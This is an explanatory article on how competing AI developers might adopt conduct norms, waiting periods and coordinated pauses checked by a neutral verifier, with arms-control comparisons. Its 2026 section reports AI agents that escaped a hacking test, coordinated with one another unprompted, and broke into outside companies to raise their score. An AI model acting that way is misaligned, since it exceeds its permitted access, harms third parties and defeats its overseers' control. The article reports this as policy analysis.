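# Conduct norms among competing AI developers and the need for a neutral verifier

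## Why competing AI developers might agree on rules of conduct

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. In 2026 the best-known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (also called SpaceXAI), and they compete for customers, investors, researchers and hardware. One way to make that competition safer is to limit what these companies may build. Another is to adopt conduct norms, which are shared rules about how a developer acts, whatever it is able to build. For example, a developer might wait before putting a new model to certain uses, release it in stages, or report accidents to the government and its rivals. A company has little reason to keep such rules if it suspects others are breaking them. This is the reason for proposing a neutral verifier, a body that checks all rivals by the same rules and gains nothing from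 what it finds.

### From training run to release

A model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, which have arbitrary values before training. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a program runs text through the model, compares the model's prediction of the next fragment with the actual one, and adjusts each weight in the direction that would have improved the prediction. It repeats this over trillions of fragments. In later stages, developers give the model tasks, such as repairing a faulty program, score the attempts, and adjust the weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. Engineers measure the calculation this takes, called compute, in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual additions and multiplications that a chip performs. A large run can last for months, so engineers save copies of the weights along the way. Each copy, called a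 checkpoint, is a usable model that anyone with the file and enough hardware can run.

A new model does not come into existence at a single moment. Staff can test a checkpoint, or use it to work on the company's own code, while training continues. Release is a separate decision. Most frontier developers sell access and keep the weights on their own servers. Some publish the weights, which they cannot take back.

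Before a release, testers give the model questions or staged situations and study its responses, as NPR explained in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Some tests measure what the model can do, in hacking or biology for instance. Others check for bad behaviour, such as lying or doing things nobody asked for. The developer adds safeguards, tests again and decides whether to release the model. Outside testers often take part, but they join late. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies the capabilities of AI systems, told NPR that outside testers often get 10 to 14 days' notice before the public release. By then, the developer's own staff may have been using the model for months.

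One of those internal uses is research on AI itself. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do a substantial share of the work on the models that will replace them, so each generation might arrive sooner than people alone could have built it. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, writes that researchers inside the companies connect this worry with another, misalignment, in which a system's goals or behaviour depart from what its developers intended. The problem might not show until the system has more freedom to act. A misaligned model that played a large part in training its successor could pass the fault on.

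So far the loop is partial. In June 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of its internal code, according to the Axios article *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. That is the company's own count, and writing code is a smaller task than deciding which experiments to run. But even a partial loop makes delay more damaging to a company. If a better model speeds up work on the next one, a company that pauses for three months loses that time and some of the speed it would have gained.

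### The fear of slowing down alone

Two developers of about equal strength may both believe that the next few steps are dangerous. If both slow down, each forgoes some revenue but keeps its position relative to the other and gains time for safety work. If both race, their relative positions are the same but they don't gain that time. Each fears slowing down alone, because customers, investors and staff would drift to the rival, which would build the dangerous system anyway. The careful company would lose ground and hardly improve safety. Each can therefore sincerely prefer that everybody slow down and still continue at full speed.

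The developers say they would slow down if they could be sure the others would too, which game theorists call an assurance game. Axios calls it the classic prisoner's dilemma, but that label is slightly off, because in a prisoner's dilemma each player does better by racing even when it is certain that its rivals have slowed down. A verifier that only supplied good information might be enough in an assurance game, where nobody wants to cheat once the doubt has gone, but it would achieve little in a prisoner's dilemma unless cheating also carried a penalty. It is hard to tell from outside which game the AI industry is playing, since a company that planned to exploit its rivals' restraint would also say that it would gladly slow down if they did.

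Whether developers agree on rules may also depend on how large they think the prize is. The New Indian Express, in *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, summarises a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that models a race between two players. The outcome depends on the gap in capability between the players, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control of the technology, and doubt about whether the prize exists. For some values both players pause, and for others both race. In between, either both would like to pause but fear exploitation, or the leader pauses while the player behind races. As the winner's advantage grows, any agreement is rational in fewer situations. The newspaper quotes President Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI, wins", which amounts to setting that advantage at its maximum and leaves anyone who believes it with almost nothing to negotiate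 about.

### How the question became practical in 2026

In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents (AI models that carry out long tasks with software tools and little supervision) escaped from a closed test of hacking skill. To get a better score on the test, they broke into at least two outside companies, Modal Labs and Hugging Face, which hosts models and data for other developers. *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (Il Foglio, 2026) cites an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which found that around 1,200 agents communicated with one another, which the test's designers had not intended, and around 700 joined the attack. Nobody was harmed, and the economic damage was slight.

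According to Nolan, Hugging Face had detected and contained the intrusion by itself, and had gone to law enforcement, days before OpenAI connected the activity with its own testing. A rule requiring developers to report their accidents would have produced no report during those days, because OpenAI did not yet know it had had one. Nolan also reports that one of the models involved was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released, and the other was a more capable research prototype that the company said it never meant to release. A rule that takes effect only at release would not have covered the prototype.

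OpenAI did pause its own model training for a time, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced it to. A developer can evidently stop alone after a serious enough scare, but this doesn't show that it could stop for long, or before anything had gone wrong.

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI development across the whole frontier, if that became necessary. They did not call for a slowdown now. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi gives 1,224 signatures for the day after publication, and the programmer and blogger Simon Willison later recorded 1,324. The signatories included Amodei of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist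 Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, but hardly anyone from xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies.

The letter's weight is debatable. One early tally, which thezvi reproduces, compared the signatures with staff numbers from LinkedIn and found that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed. These shares are small, but they were much larger among senior people. Signing also required little commitment, since the letter asked only for preparation. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks that superhuman AI would probably destroy humanity, complained that phrases like "emerging risks" let readers think of hacked companies when many signatories had extinction in mind. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they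 wanted the ability to pause, with a third party's support when the time came, rather than a pause itself. Nolan's other sources argue for a verifier because no company can credibly slow down by itself. They say the companies want neutral guidance, backed by a government, that can confirm a slowdown is really happening and hold everyone to the same rules at the same time.

The most detailed proposal from inside the industry, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), appeared on 12 September. Amodei wrote that the calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense to him because the models of that time were too weak to teach anyone much about the dangers of later ones. He gave two reasons for thinking differently now. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. The second was the Hugging Face incident, in which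 a swarm of agents pursued a goal nobody had given them. He feared, though he offered no calculation, that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet's infrastructure and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. By "pacing" he means that companies continue training but take enough time to make their models safe, and that outsiders confirm it.

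His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier developer admits embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing access much like an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished model. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.
2. Frontier developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and would need government support.
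3. The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, China above all, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately and on its own. The Indian Express reports that this means providing desks in its offices, access badges, company laptops, and permissions close to those of the internal risk team. It also reports that Amodei would begin the third step with narrow agreements, such as a ban on AI help with biological weapons, and only later seek a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement.

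Il Foglio distinguishes the first step of this plan from the other two. The first requires Anthropic to give up money, secrecy and freedom of management, which makes its promise easier to believe, while the others would bind its competitors. The paper remarks that in most industries, rivals who agreed on how fast to improve their products would be called a cartel. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, goes further and argues that only large, established companies could bear the burden of such rules. Representative Greg Casar, quoted in Common Dreams in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), thinks slowing down is not enough. He has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to outlaw AI too powerful for humans to control.

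Il Foglio also asks whether the world needs a global agreement on the pace of technology to stop agents from escaping a badly configured test. It recommends certified containment, fast incident reporting and full liability for negligence. This is a fair objection to the essay's use of the incident, which supports rules about containment and reporting much more directly than a slowdown. Amodei would reply that milder incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, and that the next one may involve stronger models. But containment and reporting rules are also rules of conduct, so someone who fully accepts the objection can still want the companies to share some norms and have someone check them.

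Amodei's rivals responded quickly. *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, in Outlook India, reports that Altman agreed on the need to pace the frontier and said OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-level access. NPR later reported only that Altman had said he was interested. Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right" but named no policy. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, by the essayist Alberto, also counts Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among the supporters. Of the three, only Altman offered anything an outsider could later check.

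Two weeks later, on 29 September, Trump and six executives signed a one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" at the White House. "Super intelligence" is his administration's new official name for AI. The executives were Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and several others attended but did not sign, as Hindustan Times reported in *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

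IANS, in *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*, quotes the text at some length. It commits each company to four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, covering cyber, biological and chemical threats and unintended hacking by the model itself
- an internal team that makes sure these controls work
- "an independent external auditor or evaluator" who assesses them
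- an independent committee of the board, which receives the reports and sees that the company fixes the problems.

The companies will also meet regularly to set standards, and the text allows for the commitments to become law "over time". In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summarized the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a second essay dated November, Amodei (2026) wrote that the accord had advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators. The steps are similar but not equivalent, since an auditor who visits once a year would satisfy the third layer. None of the four layers addresses the pace of development. The auditor reports to the company's own board, and the accord has no provision for showing the findings to competitors, so it does little for a developer that would slow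 down if it could be sure the others would too. Business Standard, in *US AI accord*, points out that the accord also establishes no common auditor and no single method of testing. Each company may therefore choose its own auditor and, until the regular meetings produce a standard, its own tests.

The November essay went further than the accord by proposing legislation, including a possible waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may help build its successor. Amodei announced at the same time that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had already asked whether an industry should be allowed to regulate itself when the company proposing the rules was also, in his view, winning the race. By the end of 2026, most leading developers had publicly accepted that some rules of conduct are needed,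 but they had not agreed on which rules to adopt or who should check compliance.

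## What a conduct norm is, and how it differs from a limit on capability

A conduct norm restricts what an AI developer does, whereas a capability limit restricts what may exist or what a company may possess, for example by capping a model's size or abilities. Arms control specialists make a similar distinction between operational, or behavioural, measures and structural ones. Operational measures restrict what a country does with its forces, such as where it holds exercises, how much notice it gives and how close its ships may come to a rival's. Structural measures restrict the number and kind of missiles, tanks or ships a country may have.

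A rule is a capability limit if an inspector could tell whether a company has broken it just from knowing what every model on the company's servers can do now. It is a conduct norm if the inspector would also need to know what the staff did with the models, when they did it, or whom they told. Two companies with identical models could therefore get opposite verdicts under a conduct norm, but not under a capability limit.

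A conduct norm can still mention capability in its trigger, the condition that brings it into force. Suppose developers had to report any model able to design a dangerous virus. The duty would apply only to very capable models, but a company that reported its model could keep it.

### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

The best-known purely operational agreement dates from 1972. During the 1960s American and Soviet warships followed each other at close range. Captains cut across each other's path, gun crews aimed at passing ships, and pilots flew low over the other side's decks. In May 1967 the American destroyer USS Walker collided with Soviet warships twice in two days in the Sea of Japan. A year later a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea after flying low past the carrier USS Essex. Both governments wanted to keep watching each other's fleets, but they didn't want an incident like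 these to start a war.

On 25 May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Agreement on the Prevention of Incidents On and Over the High Seas, known as the Incidents at Sea Agreement. Under the agreement, ships must not aim guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships in mock attacks, launch objects towards them or shine searchlights at their bridges. They must also avoid manoeuvring through the other side's formations. Pilots must not stage mock attacks on ships, perform aerobatics over them or drop objects dangerously close to them. The agreement allows surveillance but requires a ship watching another to stay far enough away to avoid any risk of collision, without specifying a distance in metres.

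Other provisions helped captains predict what other ships would do. Ships in sight of each other had to signal what they were doing by flag, light or sound, using the International Code of Signals, and the navies agreed on extra signals for military operations such as preparing to launch aircraft. As a rule, each side gave three to five days' warning of activities on the high seas that could endanger ships or aircraft. After a collision or other incident, the navies exchanged information through their attachés in Moscow and Washington, and their delegations met once a year to review how the agreement was working.

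The agreement does not limit the number, size or armament of ships, and it created no outside inspector. The crew of an endangered ship could see a violation for themselves, and their admirals could raise it at the yearly meeting. One day after the signing, at the same Moscow summit, Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed a structural agreement, part of SALT I, which froze the number of launchers for long-range nuclear missiles.

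The sea agreement did not end dangerous encounters. In February 1988 two Soviet ships deliberately bumped the American warships Yorktown and Caron in the Black Sea. The Americans were sailing in waters that Moscow claimed as its own, and the agreement covered only the high seas. Conduct norms generally have this weakness, because they cover only the acts and places that the drafters could agree on and do not reduce either side's ability to do what they leave out.

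### Behavioural arms control

Kühn and Williams (2024) argue in *Behavioral Arms Control and East Asia* that the United States should pursue operational rules with China because structural ones are unattainable. By 2023 the American and Russian governments had suspended, abandoned or hollowed out almost all of their nuclear agreements. China was never part of that system and avoids bilateral deals that limit particular weapons. Partisanship in Congress has made it hard for any American president to conclude and keep a treaty. Kühn and Williams also doubt that the kind of regulation classical arms control applied to missiles suits AI, which has both civilian and military uses.

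Behavioural arms control has been defined as informal initiatives that reduce military risk by addressing "the actions, rather than the capabilities, that can lead to escalation". It has three main features. Informality means governments make joint or unilateral declarations instead of negotiating a treaty with its own supporting organisation. Responsibility means the rules apply to activities such as manoeuvres and deployments, rather than to numbers of weapons, as in the New START treaty. Multidimensionality means the rules can cover non-nuclear technologies and countries other than the two largest powers.

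Whether a rule concerns conduct is a separate question from whether it is voluntary. As an example of informality, Kühn and Williams give the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives at the end of the Cold War, in which Washington and Moscow each announced cuts to their short-range nuclear weapons. These initiatives were informal, but they were structural because they cut existing weapons. Conversely, a statute that made every AI developer wait 90 days before using a new model for research would be a legally binding conduct norm.

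Kühn and Williams also see a difficulty with their own proposal, since somebody has to decide what counts as responsible behaviour. They cite research suggesting that informal arrangements suit powerful states because such arrangements constrain power less than formal institutions do. Rules written mainly by the United States and its allies may serve those countries' interests and put off China. The most practical answer Kühn and Williams give is that other countries can offer to support a rule in return for influence over its content. Anthropic faces a similar suspicion because it proposes rules for an industry that it may be leading.

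They want rules of behaviour to impose real constraints, and hope these will serve as a bridge until governments can again agree to limit and reduce weapons. This modest case for conduct norms carries over to AI fairly well. Competitors who cannot agree on a limit to how capable models can be might still agree to warn each other before doing something dangerous with one.

### What the candidate norms govern

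Developers and their critics have proposed norms for almost every stage of a model's development and use. For training, Anthropic promised in 2023 to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safeguards fell behind. Senator Bernie Sanders's office quotes this promise in a statement on his bill to ban superintelligence, along with later promises by Meta to "stop development" and by OpenAI to "halt further development" in similar circumstances. His office accuses all three companies of doing nothing meaningful to keep their word. That is too strong for OpenAI, which paused some training after the Hugging Face attack. But none of the quoted phrases contains a test that an outsider could use to determine when the company has to stop.

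Norms on internal use cover what a company does with a model before anyone outside can buy it. Anthropic's current wording restricts "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models", on terms discussed below.

An early release norm, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, with stronger safeguards at each level. In it, the company promised to "commit to define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3", so that it would know how to recognize the next level of danger before its models reached it. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude 4 Opus with ASL-3 protections. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the policy by then contained general capability thresholds for ASL-4 but lacked the detailed "warning sign evaluations" that the company had promised. Anthropic replied that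 the 2023 text was outdated and that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked. Both accounts can be true, since a company that writes its own norm can also rewrite it. In this case the change was in a marked-up document that few people would open.

Developers also show restraint without a rule. *"I take responsibility": Amodei defends Anthropic's race to the top* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amodei's statement that Anthropic held back its Mythos model for four months. This wasn't a norm, though it may have been a costly and responsible decision, because no rival could have known in advance that Anthropic would do it or counted on its doing so again. A US government release procedure comes closer to a norm. An executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before public release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders,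 Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

One unusual norm concerns the treatment of rivals. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" project came close to building artificial general intelligence first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". The Charter defines artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It suggests that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. If OpenAI honoured the clause, it would remove a competitor from the race at the most dangerous moment, which no pause or waiting period does. But OpenAI would itself judge whether the rival shared its values and how near it was to success, and a company convinced of its own superior caution will seldom find that a rival qualifies. Norms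 can also concern customers. Constantin reports that Anthropic has turned away firms under Chinese control.

Disclosure norms tell a developer what it must reveal and to whom. A framework Anthropic proposed in June 2026 would require developers to test their models and "publish summaries of the results" (Quartz, 2026). At least one qualified independent evaluator would review the findings, and companies that repeatedly broke the rules would pay rising penalties tied to their worldwide revenue. Publication gives everyone the same summary, but a summary can leave out details that a competitor or regulator would need to act.

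### Anthropic's waiting period and delayed training run

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic adopted its own waiting period. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. It may use the model for alignment, safety and security work from the first day. Amodei describes this as an experiment. For legislation, he proposes 60 to 90 days as a starting point, which a qualified agency could extend substantially.

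*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes Amodei's argument that recursive self-improvement comes in degrees. At the mild end, AI companies have for years used models to speed up calculations on their chips and to write code that filters data. At the other extreme, a model would build its successor, and that successor would build the next one, without any human taking part or understanding the process. Amodei thinks this may become possible soon and that no company should do it. The waiting period is his attempt to draw a line between the two. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, adds his argument that even a short delay stops a new model from immediately starting work on the next.

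The delay limits speed by setting a minimum time between generations. If each model must wait W days before it may help build its successor, the cycle cannot repeat more than 365/W times a year, however fast the research becomes. A 14-day wait allows at most 26 generations a year, a 60-day wait allows six, and a 90-day wait allows four.

A 14-day wait changes little at the present pace. A developer that takes 90 days to get from one frontier model to the next would take at most 104, and probably fewer, because its staff and older models would keep working during the wait. But if AI ever cut those 90 days to 10, the same wait could more than double the interval, to as much as 24 days. So the rule would matter most in the situation Amodei fears.

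However, the wording has gaps. The period it sets begins after training, but staff can already use a checkpoint while a run continues. Read literally, the rule does not cover that use. The rule also applies only to models that advance the frontier, and the proposed law would apply only to models with "significantly greater" capabilities. A developer could make many small improvements, none significant by itself.

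Häggström, who wants AI companies to stop altogether, finds the promise absurdly small. He supposes that six more generations would bring AI to the point where Anthropic could no longer stop it. Six waits of 14 days would delay that point by 84 days, while the proposed legal minimum of 60 to 90 days would delay it by 12 to 18 months, which is far from trivial. He also objects that Amodei won't adopt the longer period until OpenAI and others are bound by it too. He thinks a company that might destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its rivals do. Amodei would presumably answer that a rival would then reach the same point first. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI, quoted by Common Dreams, thinks even 60 to 90 days is too fast, because nothing in the plan would prevent a dramatic acceleration from today's pace.

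The exemption for safety work is sensible, since the purpose of waiting is to give that work time, but it can be hard to decide which work qualifies. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably is alignment research, but it also makes the model a better product and research assistant. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile commentary, points out that Anthropic decides for itself what counts as safety work. Amodei's essay mentions that an evaluator could judge this, but Anthropic has not promised to publish a log of which jobs used the new model.

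Anthropic's six-week delay moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January at the earliest. Amodei said no safety incident prompted the delay and that he would extend it if he was not satisfied by January. According to The Straits Times, the company used the time to move staff into security and monitoring and to fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, adds that dozens of technical staff had already moved from teams that improve the models to safety and security, and more than 100 others were to follow. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better classifiers for detecting misuse.

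It is uncertain how far the delay set Anthropic back. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei called six weeks substantial, since American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The sceptical reply in Tech Trenches is that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the run begin. There is some evidence that the delay was real. Anthropic had told investors in its stock-market prospectus of 26 October that it was postponing a pretraining run by more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. But the prospectus also shows that Anthropic had decided on the delay more than a month before the essay presented it as a step towards pacing the industry.

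### Coordinated pausing

All of these steps bind one company. Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated pausing*, designed a scheme in which a dangerous discovery at one developer would make all of them stop. It has five steps:

1. Developers or outside evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities or helping to create biological weapons.
2. When a model fails, its developer stops training it and stops developing and deploying similar models.
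3. The other developers learn of the failure and stop work on similar models too.
4. During the pause the developer contains the model, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Work resumes only when the model reaches a safety threshold, which could be stricter than the threshold that started the pause.

During a pause, developers would also restrict customers' access to similar models already on sale and withhold related research from publication. Alaga and Schuett want participants to keep the weights of frontier models private because nobody can restrict access to a file that thousands of people have downloaded.

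The scheme comes in four versions, which differ mainly in who has the power to check and decide.

| Version | Who runs the tests | Who checks that developers pause | Who informs the others | Who decides when work resumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers or outside parties | Nobody, apart from public pressure and whistleblowers | The developer, by publishing results | Each developer |
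| Pausing agreement | An auditor | The other developers, with contractual penalties | The developer whose model failed | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all | The auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
| Required pausing | An auditor | A regulator | The regulator | The regulator |

Voluntary pausing is the easiest option to arrange, but also the easiest to evade. A developer that runs its own tests can design them, perhaps unintentionally, so that its models stay just below the danger threshold. Even one company that refuses to join may be enough to cause severe harm. A contract is more binding, but a developer could still break it and pay the penalty. Contracts may also raise antitrust problems, which is one reason Alaga and Schuett suggest separate contracts with a third party such as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

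They prefer the mutual auditor, which they consider close to the best compromise between what would be good for society and what developers might accept. Every company would face the same tests and thresholds, and the auditor could check compliance to some extent because it would have access to the models. When developers use different auditors, it is harder to agree on a common danger threshold, and a company that has fallen behind might even welcome a failed test because it would stop the leaders. Still, one auditor's judgement could cost developers billions of dollars. The tests are also risky, since an evaluator has to draw out dangerous behaviour to find it. Required pausing would add a regulator that could investigate and fine developers, but it needs a government willing to pass the law.

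Alaga and Schuett cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought developers should pause if they found sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Experts can agree on this more easily while "sufficiently" is undefined. The paper leaves open where the danger threshold should lie and which models count as "similar", and an actual pause would depend on both.

### Whether waiting periods, pauses and speed limits concern conduct

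A waiting period is a conduct norm by the inspector's test. On the tenth day of the wait, a company that has kept the rule and a company that has broken it have the same model on their servers, and only a record of how each has used the model can show which one broke the rule. The rule applies only to more capable models, but it restricts their use.

A pause in training is harder to classify. While the pause lasts, the inspector would find a forbidden new checkpoint on the list, so the rule works like a capability limit. Afterwards the same model becomes legal, and compliance depends on when training began. The classification therefore depends on how the pause ends. Anthropic's six-week delay concerned timing, since the company remained free to build the same model in January. An indefinite pause caps capability at the level the industry has already reached.

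The open letter of 2023 falls in between. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section (2026)* reproduces its call for developers to stop "the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. This was a capability limit with an expiry date, but nobody could say whether it would end on that date. Coordinated pausing has a similar ambiguity. The pause is temporary if developers can make the failed model safe, but otherwise the rule becomes a ban on that kind of model, which no one voted for.

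People use "speed limit" for two different things. Amodei applies it to the waiting period, which restricts use. A more literal speed limit would cap how much the best model may improve in a year, which would be a capability limit that rises on a schedule. His proposal to block models that cross capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety combines a conduct norm with a capability limit. Under it, one company could lawfully train a model that another company, with worse safeguards, could not. For a developer with no way to improve its safeguards, the threshold would act as a capability limit. The inspector would need to know about the safeguards as well as the models.

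OpenAI has moved closer to a pure capability limit, at least in words. On the day Amodei published his essay, Altman wrote that "we need limits on how smart superintelligence can get relative to people", according to Tech Trenches. OpenAI's accompanying statement contains no numerical threshold, timetable or enforcement body, so it isn't yet a conduct norm or a capability limit.

### The case for a ban

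Some critics think conduct norms cannot be enough, because the danger lies in having the system at all. A careful captain makes a collision less likely, but unlike the guns on his ship, a sufficiently capable AI system might act by itself. Rules about how its owner should handle it would be of little use once the owner had lost control. Sanders compares developers to drivers racing towards a cliff, who should brake rather than ease off the accelerator.

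A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would prohibit anyone from developing or deploying artificial superintelligence. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines this as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or could easily be modified to do so. The definition also covers any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A new federal department would monitor frontier systems at every stage and oversee the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could be dissolved, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

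The bill would also pause advanced development until the department was fully staffed and had its rules in place. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, companies could not train, modify or fine-tune any covered system, or deploy systems they had not yet released. The House bill defines covered systems by the amount of compute used in training. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) lists supporters within the industry, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself. Scholz thinks the most likely result of the present course is an existential catastrophe. The newspaper considers the bill unlikely to pass Congress.

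Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) objects to the definition because, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits they want to ban. The objection has some force against the summary's wording, since a current model arguably matches people across a broad range of tasks. It has less force against the version in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, which covers only systems that exceed human performance "across most domains". Better drafting could weaken the objection further, but as AI approaches human performance, whether the ban covers a system will depend more on how words like "most" and "broad" are interpreted.

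Other replies concern the ban itself. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026), a frequent critic of the AI industry, opposes a permanent ban by the United States alone. He accepts that the world may need a temporary pause, even one of several years, and wants a federal AI agency. Amodei calls even a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes developers can make AI safe.

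Of these reasons, the fear of authoritarian states is an argument against stopping alone, and it would largely disappear if China stopped too and others could confirm it. The other reasons would apply even to a pause that bound everyone. The blogger thezvi therefore wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included all relevant parties. If he would, his disagreement with supporters of a ban is largely about verification. If not, it stems from his confidence that developers can build AI safely, which thezvi thinks the essay does not explain.

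Supporters of stricter rules dispute the belief that careful developers can manage the risk. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, whom Common Dreams cites, argue that nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a model might become, so approving models case by case would give official approval to risky development. This is a serious objection to Amodei's capability thresholds and to any pause that begins with a failed test. It is also a problem for a ban on superintelligence, because officials would need to identify the banned systems before they did any harm. Legislators can reduce that uncertainty by setting the limit well below the feared level and basing it on something easier to measure than intelligence, as the bill's temporary pause does with compute. However, the pause would also stop work on many systems that are probably harmless.

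## How far conduct norms depend on limits tied to the technology

Conduct norms are attractive partly because they might outlast the technology they govern. A ceiling on training compute goes out of date when somebody finds a way to train with less compute, whereas a duty to report accidents should mean much the same in ten years. The Incidents at Sea Agreement offers some support for this, since it doesn't limit the size or speed of ships and the US and Soviet navies did not have to renegotiate it whenever one of them launched a better destroyer. But any captain can recognise a warship by sight, while some of the norms proposed for AI apply to models that can only be identified by measurement, such as those that advance the frontier. A measure that suits present models may be useless for later ones.

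To see where a norm depends on the technology, it helps to divide it into five parts:

- who is bound, meaning the companies or people the rule covers
- the trigger, which brings the rule into force
- the required act, meaning what they must do or refrain from doing
- the exemptions
- the end condition, which releases them from the duty.

An incident-reporting rule, for example, might bind all frontier developers, take effect when a model breaks into someone else's system, require a report to the government, exempt details that would help criminals, and end when the developer files the report. Any of these five parts can contain a limit tied to the technology, even when the rule as a whole is about conduct.

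### What the waiting period has to measure

Anthropic's waiting period binds Anthropic and ends after 14 days, and neither of these terms needs measurement. Unlike an amount of compute, a number of days does not go out of date as development speeds up.

It is harder to define what triggers the rule. According to Channel NewsAsia's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself*, a Reuters report, the rule applies to each model that "advances the frontier", but this could mean Anthropic's own frontier or the whole industry's. If it means Anthropic's, the company can run the same tests on its old and new models, though it must still decide what to do when the new one is better at programming but no better at biology. If it means the industry's, a company slightly behind the leader would never have to wait, and no company could be sure it was ahead, since its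 rivals may have stronger unreleased models. Amodei's proposed law would apply to models with significantly greater capabilities, so someone would also have to decide what counts as significant.

The 14 days are counted from the end of training, which assumes that training ends. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* mentions "continual learning" among the research problems that automated AI research might suddenly solve. A model that learned continually would keep changing as it worked, so there might be no finished version from which to start counting.

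The norm requires a company to keep the new model out of research aimed at making future models more capable, so someone has to decide which uses count as that research. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* raises the same difficulty about its preferred scheme, in which outside assessors hold each company below a maximum level of risk. The assessors would have to work out which uses of AI inside a company help to automate AI research. Complete logs would not settle this. Suppose an engineer asks the new model to double the speed of a testing program that measures both safety and capability. The engineer can spend the saved hours on either. A rule that listed today's research methods would be easy to apply, but it would miss methods invented later. A rule based on the purpose of the research would cover those methods, but someone would have to judge the purpose.

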